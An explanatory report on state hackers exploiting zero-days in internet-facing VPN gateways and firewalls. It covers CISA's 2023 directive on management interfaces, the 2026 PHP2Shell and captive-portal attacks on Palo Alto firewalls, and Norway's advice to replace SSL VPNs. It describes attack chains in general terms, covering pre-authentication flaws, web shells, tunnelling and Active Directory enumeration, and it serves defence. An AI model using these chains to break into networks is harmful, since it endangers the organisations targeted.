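# Taking Vulnerable Appliances Off the Internet as a Defence Against State Zero-Day Attacks

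## Why attackers with zero-days go for internet-facing appliances

An edge device is a VPN gateway, firewall, router, load balancer or similar product that sits between an organisation's network and the internet. Almost every organisation runs at least one, usually a closed box from a vendor such as Cisco, Fortinet, Ivanti or Palo Alto Networks. For several years, state hacking groups, especially Chinese ones, have been entering networks through zero-days in these devices, meaning flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor has a fix available.

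Defenders cannot patch a zero-day until a fix exists, so governments and companies have mostly tried taking services off the internet, replacing one kind of remote access with another, or pressing vendors to build better products. How much these measures help depends on what an edge device has to do for its users.

Official definitions of "edge device" differ slightly. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, covers technology at a network's boundary that is accessible from the public internet or other outside systems. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Mitigation strategies for edge devices* also includes internet-facing servers and internet-of-things devices. The attacks discussed here mostly involve the narrower group, devices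 that carry or filter other machines' traffic.

### One employee's connection

Suppose an employee working from home needs a file from an internal server. The server has no internet address, so her laptop has to go through the company's VPN gateway, which has one. Her VPN program looks up the gateway's public address and sends it a first packet, typically to port 443, the port that secure websites normally use. The gateway replies, and the two machines set up an encrypted session with TLS, the protocol that also protects web browsing. During this setup, the gateway presents a certificate and both sides work out a shared key. The laptop then requests the login page through the encrypted session, and a small web server on the gateway reads the request and sends the page back.

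The user types her name, her password and a code from her phone only at this point. The gateway checks them against the company's directory of accounts, assigns the laptop an internal address, and from then on passes packets between the laptop and the internal network.

The gateway runs the code that comes before the password check for anyone who sends it a packet, because it cannot tell an employee from an intruder until they log in. The company also cannot easily limit connections to a list of approved addresses, since employees may connect from home one day and a hotel the next.

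A pre-authentication flaw is one that an attacker can use without logging in, so he only needs to be able to reach the device. For example, the program that reads a gateway's login requests might set aside 256 bytes for a field and never check the field's length. If an attacker sends a longer field, the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, and with enough skill he can make the gateway run his own instructions. A second login factor does not stop him, because he gets in before the gateway has processed any password.

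Many of the flaws in internet-facing appliances are simple. In command injection, for example, the device inserts text from a web request into a system command, so an attacker can send text that contains a command of their own. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), the Google Threat Intelligence Group's yearly zero-day review, found such flaws common in web-facing enterprise appliances. These flaws often give an attacker reliable control of a device without the difficult work of corrupting its memory.

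The defender's concern is therefore exposure, meaning the set of services on a device that anyone on the internet can send traffic to. A flaw in any other service may be just as serious, but an attacker on the internet cannot reach it directly.

### Management interfaces and user-facing services

The same appliance usually runs two kinds of service. One is user-facing, like the login portal in the example, and the device must offer it to outsiders to do its job. The other is the management interface, which is the web page, command line or other service through which administrators configure the device. A handful of people use it, generally from places the organisation knows in advance.

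Attackers target both the management interfaces and the VPN portals of internet-facing appliances. Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (2026) reports that in October 2026 attackers exploited the internet-facing management interface of Palo Alto Networks firewalls and crashed Cisco firewalls, without logging in, through the SSL VPN (remote access through a web-based TLS service on the gateway). An organisation can take a management interface off the internet without disrupting its remote staff, but if it switches off the VPN portal, they cannot work until it provides a replacement.

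Internet-facing appliances tend to become more exposed over time. *Managing edge devices* (2024), a factsheet from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes how each generation of these products adds features, some of which need more open ports, and how a configuration mistake can expose a feature that nobody outside needs to reach. Many organisations do not know which edge devices they have or what on them is reachable from the internet, and the centre's first recommendation is to make an inventory of both.

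### What an attacker gains from the box

Public web servers are also reachable from the internet, but an intruder gains more by controlling an edge device, and the defender can see little of what happens on it.

A VPN gateway or firewall connects the internet to an organisation's internal network, and its software commonly runs with high privileges. Login details pass through it, and an intruder who collects them can later log in as an employee, which the NCSC points out is hard to distinguish from legitimate use. Some devices can also decrypt traffic to inspect it. If the organisation has turned that feature on, an intruder who controls the device may be able to read everything that passes through it.

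On laptops and servers, companies normally run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records what programs do and raises an alarm at odd behaviour. Most edge devices don't have it. Charrier and colleagues write that this makes it hard for defenders to notice an intrusion and to gather evidence of it afterwards. The device's own logs are a poor substitute because an intruder can alter them or turn them off. Customers of Ivanti Connect Secure, a widely used VPN gateway, could not read the system logs without sending them to the vendor for decryption. The Ivanti attacks of early 2024 also revealed that the product contained software libraries years out of date, with critical flaws of their own that an intruder could use once inside.

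Intruders are also hard to remove. According to the NCSC, a backdoor on an edge device can survive a patch and a reboot, and in extreme cases the only sure remedy is to replace the hardware.

After compromising the device, the intruder moves to other systems in the network, which is called lateral movement. The security company CrowdStrike, quoted by Help Net Security, says the Chinese group it calls Warp Panda typically enters through an internet-facing edge device and then moves to VMware vCenter, the software an organisation uses to administer its virtual servers. There the group installs malware that gives it long-term covert access. The edge device was of little interest to the group except as a way in.

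### Where states get zero-days, and what patching can do

A state can build up a stock of unknown flaws by employing researchers to take products apart, or by paying contractors and commercial suppliers to do so. Charrier and colleagues attributed more of the zero-days of 2025 to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware to governments, than to traditional state espionage groups, although these vendors concentrate on phones and browsers. A state can also steal material that helps it find flaws. In a 2025 campaign using malware named BRICKSTORM, intruders whom Google's analysts link to China went after technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code, which can be searched for new flaws. States can also require companies to disclose flaws to them. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry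 ministry within two days of learning of them, which gives the state a chance to know of a flaw before customers have a fix. Patching cannot stop the first use of any flaw in such a stock, because a vendor can only patch a flaw it has learned of. Until a patch is available, a fully updated device is as vulnerable to the flaw as a neglected one.

Patching matters a great deal from the day a flaw is disclosed. When the two Ivanti zero-days became public in January 2024, the attackers moved from a few chosen targets to mass exploitation around the world, and other groups joined in once someone had published working attack code. Charrier and colleagues see a wider pattern of this kind among Chinese groups, which seem to share exploits with one another faster than they used to. Defenders are slower. For flaws in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV), Verizon's *2026 Data Breach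 Investigations Report* (2026) gives a median of 43 days to a full fix, up from 32 the year before. A week after detection, between 60% and 70% of vulnerable instances were still unfixed, and that share barely changed over four years of data. These figures cover all kinds of products, so they are weak evidence about edge devices in particular, but a VPN gateway is awkward to patch because remote staff lose their connection while it restarts.

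### How many zero-days and breaches involve edge devices

The published shares look contradictory until one checks what each of them counts.

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. They define a zero-day as a vulnerability that attackers exploited in the wild before a patch was publicly available. Of the 90, 43 were in enterprise products, including 21 in security and networking products. Fourteen of the 90 (about 16%) affected edge devices, though the analysts think this count is too low because intrusions on devices without monitoring often go unseen.

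The share is much higher for state espionage groups, with edge devices and security appliances involved in just over half of the zero-day exploitation that the Google team could attribute to them. Chinese groups accounted for at least 10 zero-days in 2025, twice as many as in 2024 but fewer than the 12 in 2023. With numbers this small, two or three more discoveries would noticeably change the percentages. These counts also don't measure the number of victims, since one flaw in a popular gateway can give attackers access to thousands of networks.

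Attackers can't exploit all of these flaws without first logging in. The Google team gives two examples for China. CVE-2025-0282 let attackers take over Ivanti VPN gateways without a login, but CVE-2025-21590, a flaw in the operating system of Juniper routers, is useful only to someone who already has privileged access to the router. Closing a port to the internet would have stopped attackers from exploiting the Juniper flaw only if it had also kept them from getting that access.

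Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if disclosure of data to an unauthorised party is confirmed. In its latest data, for November 2024 to October 2025, "network" assets were involved in 5% of breaches where the affected asset was known, up from 1.5% a year earlier. The category includes routers, firewalls and telephone equipment. Verizon has now added remote-access cases to it, so the 0.3% published in the older edition is not comparable. Criminals carried out most of these breaches, and state-affiliated groups were behind close to 15% of the breaches by outsiders.

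Edge devices and VPNs made up 22% of the targets of exploited vulnerabilities in Verizon's 2025 DBIR, up from 3%. That edition, covered in SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances*, is the source of the 22% figure sometimes cited with the wrong year. The figure is a share of vulnerability exploitation, not of all breaches. In the 2026 data, exploiting a vulnerability was the first step in 31% of breaches, making it the most common way in.

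Edge devices play a part in a small but growing share of all breaches, and in about half of the known zero-day attacks by state spies. VPNs were the route in for roughly 16% of the breaches that Verizon classes as system intrusions, but some of those attackers used stolen passwords rather than a software flaw. An organisation could remove every zero-day from its gateway and still let in an attacker with an employee's credentials.

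### Four things a defender can do

A defender can remove the service, restrict who can reach it, replace the product, or limit what a compromised device can reach. Removing the service or restricting access works even against a flaw that no defender knows about, because the attacker's traffic never reaches the faulty code. Limiting what the device can reach also works without knowledge of the flaw, but only after the attacker is in. Replacing the product only changes the likelihood of a compromise.

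Removal is the simplest of the four. The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to disable ports and services they do not need and to keep management interfaces off the internet. Outsiders cannot attack a service through a closed port, even if the service has bugs. But removal only suits services that outsiders do not need. An intruder who got in another way may still reach a management interface from the inside. A firewall with no open services also still processes the packets it filters, so attackers can reach a flaw in its filtering code.

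Restriction keeps the service running but limits who can reach it. For a management interface, a short list of permitted addresses may be enough. Remote staff connect from anywhere, so a separate component has to check each person and device before any traffic reaches the protected system. This is the idea behind zero-trust access. That component must accept connections from anyone, much as the gateway did, so part of the risk moves to it. Whether the defender gains depends on how well the component is built and maintained.

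Replacing old devices helps most clearly against known flaws. Vendors no longer issue security updates for end-of-support devices, so any flaw found in one stays unpatched. CISA urges organisations to replace these devices promptly, but many are still in use. Between June and October 2025, Verizon found 45,000 to 50,000 outdated cellular modems whose management page anyone on the internet could open.

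The case for a new product is weaker against unknown flaws, since it will have some too. Many of the zero-days in security and networking products came from missing input checks and incomplete authorisation checks, which Charrier and colleagues regard as basic failures that proper development standards can fix. A product whose maker follows such standards should still contain fewer of these flaws. But buyers can't count undiscovered flaws, and a product may have a clean record only because attackers have focused on a more popular brand.

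Organisations can prepare for a successful attack by limiting what a compromised device can reach. They do this mainly through segmentation, which means dividing a network so that control of one part does not give access to the others. The Australian Signals Directorate advises putting edge devices in their own network segments for this reason. For example, a second barrier behind the VPN gateway might let the gateway connect only to the account directory and two internal applications. An intruder on the gateway then needs another flaw or a stolen password to get further, and has to use it against servers that, unlike the gateway, run monitoring software.

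Even in a segmented network, an attacker who compromises a gateway keeps whatever access it provides, including the logins that pass through it. If one of those logins belongs to an administrator whose account can reach every segment, segmentation may not contain the attacker for long. Segmentation protects best where the organisation restricts accounts as strictly as devices.

### Model weights as a target

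An AI developer's most valuable asset behind its internet-facing appliances may be its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware. A state that steals them gets the result of a very expensive training run without paying for it. It can use the model without the developer seeing how, and train it further to remove refusals the developer built in. The developer cannot take the copy back, or cut off access to it as it could with a customer's account.

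Model weights are normally kept on internal storage, well away from the VPN gateway, and the machines that train and serve the model read them from there. An attacker who gets in through an edge device still has to move laterally to that storage, get permission to read the files, and copy a large amount of data out. Taking edge devices off the internet removes one starting point, but attackers can also start from employees' laptops, suppliers or insiders.

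## Taking management interfaces off the internet: the US rule of 2023 and the attacks of 2026

On 13 June 2023 the US agency CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to stop leaving management interfaces open to the internet. The order, a Binding Operational Directive, gave them 14 days to deal with each exposed interface they learned of. According to Dark Reading's *CISA Wants Exposed Government Devices Remediated in 14 Days*, it came soon after CISA's warning about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that had used Fortinet devices to spy on US government bodies. In October 2026 hackers broke into 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls through exposed management interfaces, so the rule can now be judged against a real attack.

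### What the directive covers

CISA's *BOD 23-02* defines a management interface as a dedicated interface, accessible over a network, that is meant only for authorised users to administer a device, a group of devices or the network itself. The order applies to such interfaces on routers, switches, firewalls, VPN concentrators (gateways that handle many VPN connections), proxies and load balancers. It also applies to out-of-band server management interfaces such as HP's iLO and Dell's iDRAC. These are separate controllers that let an administrator operate a server remotely even when its main system is down.

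The interface must also use a network protocol for remote management over the public internet. CISA names 13 examples, from Telnet, which sends passwords unencrypted, to HTTPS and SSH, which encrypt the whole session. Encrypted interfaces aren't exempt, and they shouldn't be, because an attacker can send a malicious request just as easily over an encrypted connection.

The order does not cover national security systems, certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, or the web portals and programming interfaces (APIs) through which customers manage what they rent from a cloud provider. It usually does cover devices that an agency runs on rented infrastructure, according to the implementation guidance for CISA's *BOD 23-02*. An agency with a virtual firewall in a cloud therefore has to hide the firewall's own administration page from the internet, while the provider's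 console stays exposed. Someone who logs in to that console with an administrator's stolen password may be able to reconfigure or delete the same firewall. The agency could hardly close the console, because the provider runs it for all its customers. CISA issued a separate directive on cloud services, BOD 25-01, in December 2024.

The definition leaves a larger gap: a VPN login portal doesn't count as a management interface, because ordinary employees use it. An agency can fully comply with the order and still have a VPN gateway that anyone on the internet can send packets to.

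### Removal, or a checkpoint in front

Within 14 days of the day CISA notifies it, or the day it discovers the interface on its own, the agency must either make the interface accessible only from its internal network or put a policy enforcement point in front of it. A policy enforcement point is a component, separate from the protected system, that admits or refuses each connection. An agency that can't do either in time must tell CISA and submit a remediation plan within the same 14 days. The order also requires agencies to protect every device they add later in one of these two ways.

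CISA scans for exposed interfaces and notifies agencies of any it finds. It expects agencies to keep their own inventory, but the order does not require one. CISA accepts almost any barrier as removal, including unplugging the interface from the internet-facing network, moving it to a separate virtual network, giving it an address that the internet cannot route to, or blocking it with a firewall.

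CISA prefers the enforcement point to the other remedy. Suppose an administrator at home wants to change a firewall rule. She connects to an access proxy, which checks her account, her second login factor and perhaps the state of her laptop. The proxy opens its own connection to the firewall's administration page only if she passes. An attacker who fails the checks cannot send anything to that page.

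Many firewalls can check an administrator's identity, but CISA wants another machine to do the first check, to protect against flaws in the interface. If the check is part of the same software as the interface, an attacker with a pre-authentication flaw may be able to skip it, and an intruder who controls the device can switch it off. If a separate proxy does the check, the attacker needs one flaw to get past it and another to take over the firewall. CISA recognises that 14 days is a short time to build this, and suggests that removing the interface may be the quicker first step.

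### Isolated management networks

An interface that is off the internet may still be reachable from thousands of computers inside the organisation. CISA's guidance includes diagrams of three acceptable layouts, which differ a good deal in how much protection they give.

In the loosest layout, any computer on the internal network can open the firewall's administration page. This layout stops an attacker on the internet from connecting directly, but not one who has infected an office laptop with a malicious email attachment.

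CISA recommends an isolated management network instead. Many network devices have a dedicated port for administration, and the organisation connects these ports to a separate network that carries no ordinary traffic. Administrators first log in to a jump box, a computer used only for administering other systems, and connect to the devices from there. A laptop elsewhere in the building cannot reach the interfaces. If the jump box fails, administrators can still get in by plugging a cable into a device's serial port. The directive does not cover serial ports unless a console server makes them accessible over the network.

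The strictest layout divides the management network into small segments and puts a policy enforcement point in front of them. This matters when an attacker controls one of the managed devices. A firewall's own management port sits on the management network, so an intruder with full control of the firewall could use the port to connect to the administration pages of neighbouring devices, even if the network is isolated from the office. To prevent this, the organisation must also block connections between the devices and enforce the block on a machine other than the firewalls.

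### How many interfaces agencies had exposed

About two weeks after the order, Censys (2023), a company that scans the public internet, published a count of exposed interfaces. Its researchers found over 13,000 internet hosts associated with more than 50 federal civilian organisations and sub-organisations. The hosts were spread across more than 100 autonomous systems, the separately run networks that make up the internet. The researchers then searched the publicly accessible services on these hosts for remote management interfaces.

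The researchers found nearly 250 web interfaces of network appliances, or roughly one for every 50 hosts. These included administration pages for Cisco, Cradlepoint, Fortinet and SonicWall products, and many of the appliances also offered SSH or Telnet. They also found several out-of-band management devices, which CISA says should never be directly accessible from the internet. The true number may have been higher, because this kind of scan misses machines that researchers cannot link to an agency.

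The Record's *CISA working with agencies to pull exposed network tools from public internet* presented the results as interfaces still exposed more than 14 days after the directive. That is accurate, but it does not show that agencies had missed a deadline, because the 14 days start when an agency learns of an interface, and CISA had promised only to begin sending its reports within 30 days. In response, CISA told The Record that it was helping agencies fix the problem in time, partly with commercial tools for spotting exposed devices.

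Most of these pages seem to have been left open by accident. The researchers thought many were misconfigured or belonged to old, forgotten systems. Others interviewed at the time blamed overworked IT teams taking shortcuts and employees connecting equipment without permission.

Outside experts disagreed about the deadline. James Cochran of the security company Tanium called it irresponsible and compared it to untangling wires by sawing through them. Joe Head of the security company Intrusion told Dark Reading that 14 days might be too long, since administrators had known for years not to expose these interfaces. Head is right that the change is usually small. Cochran's worry applies mainly to agencies whose administrators use the exposed interfaces for their daily work, and those agencies can submit a plan instead of disconnecting them immediately.

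There is much less evidence of what happened afterwards. The directive requires CISA to report on compliance to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the director of the White House budget office within six months and then yearly, but it does not require CISA to publish the reports. Censys's count covers only the starting position, so it cannot show how many of the 250 interfaces the agencies closed or how many new ones they opened.

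### The PHP2Shell attacks of October 2026

PHP is a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, and some appliance makers use it for their administration pages. In October 2026 two flaws in PHP, nicknamed PHP2Shell, became public. They let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. PAN-OS, the operating system of Palo Alto's firewalls, contained a vulnerable copy of PHP. According to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell erreicht Palo-Alto-Firewalls* (2026), the problem affected only the management web interface and its API, not the firewall's VPN portal or gateway. This was therefore an attack on the kind of service that CISA's order covers.

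PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October, after news of the flaws had leaked the day before. Attackers soon began looking for targets. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* reports that tools named after the flaws were scanning more than nine hours before the scheduled release.

Firewall owners could not install the PHP developers' fix themselves. IlSoftware.it's *Hai aggiornato PHP?* (2026) explains that PHP is part of the appliance's firmware, so the vendor has to correct its own copy, test it and send out an update. Palo Alto confirmed that all versions of PAN-OS were vulnerable, but on 22 October it had not yet shipped a fixed release, according to Help Net Security's *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers* (2026). The attacks on 23 and 24 October targeted PAN-OS 12.1 and 12.2, and Palo Alto scheduled two of its fixes for 12.1 for 29 and 30 October. PHP2Shell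 was therefore a zero-day in the sense used here for at least some owners, because they had no fix to install even though the flaw was public.

The targeted versions, 12.1 and 12.2, were the highest-numbered of the five branches that Palo Alto fixed, so TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) misleadingly describes the firewalls as running an outdated system. The outdated component was PHP 8.0.30, which those versions contained. The PHP project no longer issues security updates for version 8.1 or anything older.

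PHP2Shell gave the attackers only the limited rights of the web server, so they used a Linux flaw nicknamed Fragnesia to gain full control of the device. Linux's developers had fixed Fragnesia in May, but Palo Alto announced its own fixes only on 25 November, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Palo Alto Fixes Fragnesia Kernel Bug Chained With PHP2Shell in Firewall Attacks* reports. Even a device that received every update on the day it came out would have had both flaws on 23 October.

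### What the numbers count

The security company Dream discovered the campaign and recovered the attackers' tools and logs. Its findings, as Infosecurity Magazine and Clubic's *PHP2Shell* report them, show how the attackers chose their victims.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 19,000 | Palo Alto firewalls that the attackers found with FOFA, a Chinese search engine for internet-connected devices |
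| About 5,000 | Firewalls whose software version the attackers could identify |
| 240 | Firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea with a version that suited the exploit |
| 24 | Firewalls that the attackers took over completely |
| 25 | The 24 firewalls and one internal server that manages firewalls |

The figure of 19,000 is the number of search results, not victims, and it depends heavily on the search query. Censys' *May 7 Advisory* (2026) puts the number of internet-exposed hosts running PAN-OS at about 263,000.

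The attackers got into 10% of the 240 firewalls they targeted. Kfir Fleischer of Dream told Cybernews (*China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network*) that most of the failures were timeouts. The exploit had to match the exact software version and often failed even then. The attackers probably failed to breach most of the other 216 because the exploit was unreliable, and a more reliable one might have worked on many of them.

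Unit 42, Palo Alto's own threat research team, confirmed Dream's findings and estimated that about 0.02% of the company's installed devices had a management interface open to the internet and were affected by the campaign. This figure excludes devices that had an open interface but were not affected.

The percentage is also hard to reconcile with Dream's count. If 25 devices were 0.02% of Palo Alto's installed base, that base would be only 125,000 devices, fewer than half the hosts that Censys counted. Unit 42 may therefore have included more devices than Dream found in the attackers' logs. The comparison is rough, because the percentage is rounded and one firewall can appear in a scan under several addresses. Even a low percentage is not very reassuring when attackers choose their targets, and Dream saw a clear focus on governments.

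Dream suspects a Chinese state operation but has not named a group. Its evidence includes the four countries, the timestamps and the use of Chinese services such as FOFA and the AI models DeepSeek and Kimi. Unit 42 describes a Chinese-speaking attacker whose working hours fit China's time zone. This evidence is all circumstantial, and anyone can use FOFA or DeepSeek.

### Why a restricted interface would have stopped the entry

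The intrusion began with one web request from the internet to the management page. If the firewall had accepted connections to that page only from trusted internal addresses, the attackers could not have delivered it. Palo Alto confirmed in November that this entry route needed an interface open to the internet. Dream wrote that the interface "should never have been exposed to the internet".

The owner would not have needed to know that the firewall contained PHP. Even vendors took time to establish this for their own products. On 22 October Cisco was still checking 31 products and cloud services and had not cleared any. By 4 November the Dutch NCSC had listed 948 products that might contain the flaws, 215 of them confirmed as vulnerable. While vendors work through such lists, an administrator is much safer if nobody can reach the administration pages from outside.

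Palo Alto's severity scores show roughly how much the restriction helps. On a scale from 0 to 10, the company rated the flaw 9.2 for an interface open to the internet and 5.2 for one that accepts connections only from a dedicated jump box. Some risk remains because an insider, or someone who takes over the jump box, can still use the flaw.

Palo Alto also offered some protection without a patch through signatures, which the firewall uses to recognise and block known attacks. Some customers received the first signatures hours before PHP published its fixes. But the signatures only worked if management traffic passed through a port that the firewall inspects and the firewall could decrypt it, so many administrators would have had to rearrange their connections first. A list of permitted addresses is simpler and also keeps out attacks that match no signature.

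An administrator who restricts the interface can still leave it exposed by mistake. Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2025-0111* explains that the management page can be exposed directly or through a dataplane interface, a port for the ordinary traffic that the firewall filters. An administrator might disconnect the dedicated management port from the internet, later allow management on a dataplane port, and believe the page is closed when anyone can open it. Scanning one's own addresses from outside, as CISA does for the agencies, is a good way to catch this.

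The attack is poor evidence about whether agencies obey the order, because Dream described the main American victim only as "government-affiliated". If the victim was a federal civilian agency, it had left open an interface that CISA had banned more than three years earlier. If it was a state government, or a contractor working on its own systems, the order did not apply to it.

### From the firewall to the management server

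On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the attackers installed only a web shell, a script that lets an intruder send commands to a device through ordinary web requests. They went further with the other two, both owned by the government-affiliated organisation. One stopped responding soon after they broke in. They used the other to build a tunnel, an encrypted connection that carried their traffic through the firewall into the internal network.

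The attackers could connect through the tunnel to servers that were not reachable from the internet, including the one the organisation used to manage all its firewalls. That server ran the same vulnerable software, so the attackers reused the exploit and took it over in under 90 minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *Palo Alto Networks, PHP2Shell prende il controllo di 25 firewall*.

The server held the configuration of every firewall it managed. The attackers extracted private keys and decrypted the password of an account that the server used to query Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's users and their permissions. They used that account to list the organisation's users and groups. They then tried common passwords on many accounts and attempted to create hidden accounts. Dream could not determine whether these attempts succeeded.

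The management server shows the weakness of the loosest layout in CISA's guidance. Its interface was not on the internet, which would have satisfied the directive, but an intruder on the firewall could reach it like any other machine on the internal network. An isolated management network would have helped only if it also stopped firewalls from opening the server's administration page. Firewalls need some connection to the server that manages them, but they do not need that page. A separate device could have allowed the connection and blocked the page, and the attackers would then have needed a different flaw or a stolen login to continue.

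Closing the firewall's own interface would have been cheaper and would have kept these attackers out, but an attacker could still have taken over the management server just as easily from an infected laptop.

Patching came too late to help these victims. Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that CISA added the PHP flaws to its KEV catalog in the last week of October and gave agencies until Thursday 29 October to patch. Palo Alto had scheduled several of its fixes for 30 October, a day after that deadline. For Fragnesia, CISA set a deadline of 31 October and required agencies to check for signs of intrusion under a newer order, BOD 26-04. By then other attackers had joined in. Help Net Security reported that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont had described a ransomware group using PHP2Shell to get in through Palo Alto firewalls.

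### The captive portal attack of April and May 2026

Half a year earlier, attackers had broken into Palo Alto firewalls through the captive portal, a service that CISA's order does not cover. A captive portal is a login page that a network shows to users before it lets their traffic through. According to the security company Penligent, Palo Alto firewalls use it to help identify the user behind traffic that they cannot otherwise match to a name. The portal runs on the ports for ordinary traffic, not on the management port.

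Unit 42's *Threat Brief* describes a pre-authentication flaw in this portal that gave attackers full control of the firewall. They first tried to exploit it against one device on 9 April 2026 and failed, but got in about a week later. Palo Alto disclosed the flaw on 6 May and, according to Censys, scheduled about half of the fixes for 13 May and the rest for 28 May. The attackers could therefore use the flaw for almost four weeks between first getting in and the date the first fixes were due, and for about six weeks on some versions.

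The attackers immediately deleted crash records that might have revealed them. Four days later they installed tools on the firewall and used its own service account to query Active Directory. On 29 April they flooded the firewall with login messages, which caused a second firewall to take over its internet traffic, and then broke into that one too. Unit 42 thinks a state was probably behind the attack, but The Hacker News' *PAN-OS RCE Exploit Under Active Use Enabling Root Access and Espionage* (2026) notes that the group's origin is unknown. Chinese groups have used the same tunnelling tools, but these are open source, so their use is weak evidence that this group is Chinese.

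CISA's directive would not have prevented this attack, because an agency could have moved every management interface to an isolated network and still left the portal open to the internet.

Restricting access would still have worked. Palo Alto told customers to limit the portal to trusted parts of the network, or to turn it off if they did not need it. Most organisations can do this without much trouble, because the people who log in through a captive portal are normally already inside the network. CISA could close the gap in the rule's wording by extending the rule to any service that outsiders do not need to use.

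In both the spring and autumn attacks, the intruders used an account stored on Palo Alto equipment to explore Active Directory. Firewalls often need such an account to look up users, but an organisation can restrict what the account can read and set an alert for when it starts listing the whole directory. These measures might have slowed the attackers down or revealed them earlier, but would not have kept them off the firewall.

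An organisation cannot restrict a VPN login portal in the same way, because its remote staff have to reach it from the open internet.

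## Norway's advice to replace SSL VPNs

An organisation that takes its VPN login portal off the internet needs to give its staff another way to connect. In May 2024, Norway's National Cyber Security Centre urged every organisation in the country to replace SSL VPNs with IPsec with IKEv2, which uses open standards for encrypted tunnels and key exchange.

### What the centre recommended

The centre is part of Norway's national security authority, NSM. *Risiko 2025* (2025), NSM's yearly risk report, summarises the warning. The centre had long reported critical flaws in SSL VPN products, and attackers had used these flaws to compromise devices at several Norwegian organisations. The centre thought more zero-days in these products were likely. It wanted to reduce the amount of software an attacker could reach, so that organisations would depend less on patching each flaw in time.

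Norway advised organisations subject to its Security Act, which covers bodies important to national security, to replace their SSL VPNs by the end of 2024, and everyone else to do so by the end of 2025. Toulas, a reporter for BleepingComputer, says the earlier date also applied to operators of critical infrastructure. The dates were not legally binding, and they left the separate rules for classified systems unchanged.

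Recent attacks had made the problem more pressing. The mass exploitation of Ivanti gateways the previous winter had hit organisations in Norway too. The centre had also just warned about zero-days in Cisco ASA firewalls, which a group had been using against critical infrastructure since November 2023. The Cisco case is weaker support for the advice because, although the intruders got into web VPN sessions, Cisco could not work out how they had first entered the devices.

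Governments had worried about these products for years. CISA's *Vulnerabilities Exploited in Multiple VPN Applications* (2019) passed on a British alert about advanced hacking groups exploiting VPN products from Palo Alto, Fortinet and Pulse Secure, whose gateway Ivanti later took over. CISA (2021) and the US National Security Agency (NSA) then published guidance on choosing VPNs based on open standards. Norway's main addition was a recommended deadline for phasing out SSL VPNs.

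TechRadar's *Norway tells businesses to replace their SSL VPN* describes the steps the centre recommended for the switch. An organisation should reconfigure its VPN to use IPsec with IKEv2, or buy a product that supports it, and then move all users across. It should then turn off the SSL VPN, check that it no longer responds, and block incoming TLS traffic to the VPN server. The centre also recommended that users log in with certificates.

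The centre suggested 5G broadband for places where an IPsec connection is impossible. It advised organisations that needed more time to accept connections only from necessary countries and to store their VPN logs centrally. According to Security.NL's *Noorwegen adviseert SSLVPN's voor eind 2024 volledig te vervangen* (2024), the centre also advised them to block traffic from commercial VPN services, rented virtual servers and Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from.

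These interim measures filter out much crude scanning, but a state group can get around them by sending its traffic through a hacked home router in Norway. Central logging still helps, because an intruder who wipes the gateway's own records can't erase copies already stored on another machine.

### What an SSL VPN reads before anyone logs in

When the employee connects from home, the gateway has to read her laptop's opening message just to set up the TLS session. That message lists the encryption methods the laptop supports and carries a variable set of optional extensions.

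Anyone can complete this setup and then send web requests, which the gateway's web server has to parse. It reads the requested address, the headers, any cookies and the body, which may arrive in several pieces. In early 2024 Fortinet disclosed CVE-2024-21762, which let an attacker corrupt the memory of its SSL VPN with specially made web requests. New Zealand's NCSC said in an alert that attackers might already be exploiting it.

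Next, the web server decides which program should handle the request. Besides the login page, a gateway may offer translated text, a download of the VPN program, a check on the laptop's security settings, and a link to the company's single sign-on system. Some of these must work before login and others must not, so the gateway has to check every address correctly, including addresses that an attacker has written in an unusual way. One of the two Ivanti zero-days of January 2024 was a flaw in this check. An attacker could send a request that began with a permitted address but led to functions meant for logged-in users. The other flaw then let the attacker run commands.

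Finally, the gateway reads the login form and passes the username and password to the system that checks them. By then, a stranger's input may have passed through the TLS library, the web server, the code that sorts requests and several small programs behind it.

### What IPsec with IKEv2 reads

IPsec protects the data packets, and the two machines use IKEv2 to agree on keys and prove who they are. The laptop first sends a UDP packet, normally to port 500, containing a list of supported encryption methods, a random value and a number used to agree on the keys.

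In the classic version of this key agreement, both sides know a large prime *p* and a number *g*. The laptop picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*^*a* mod *p*, the remainder when *g* to the power *a* is divided by *p*. The gateway picks a secret number *b* and sends back *g*^*b* mod *p*. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both get *g*^*ab* mod *p*. An eavesdropper sees the two numbers they sent but can't feasibly work out this shared value from them. The laptop and the gateway then derive their encryption keys from the shared value and the random values.

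The laptop and the gateway now share a secret, but the gateway has not yet verified who is connecting. The laptop sends an encrypted message with its identity, usually a certificate, and a signature that proves it holds the matching private key. The gateway decrypts the message, reads its fields and checks the signature. If the company uses passwords, the two sides exchange further messages under another standard, EAP. The gateway creates the tunnel and accepts the employee's traffic only after the check succeeds.

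IKEv2 negotiation involves no web server, login page, web cookie or file path. Its messages consist of numbered fields in a defined format and vary far less than the input to a web application. A gateway that offers only this service therefore usually exposes less code to unauthenticated users.

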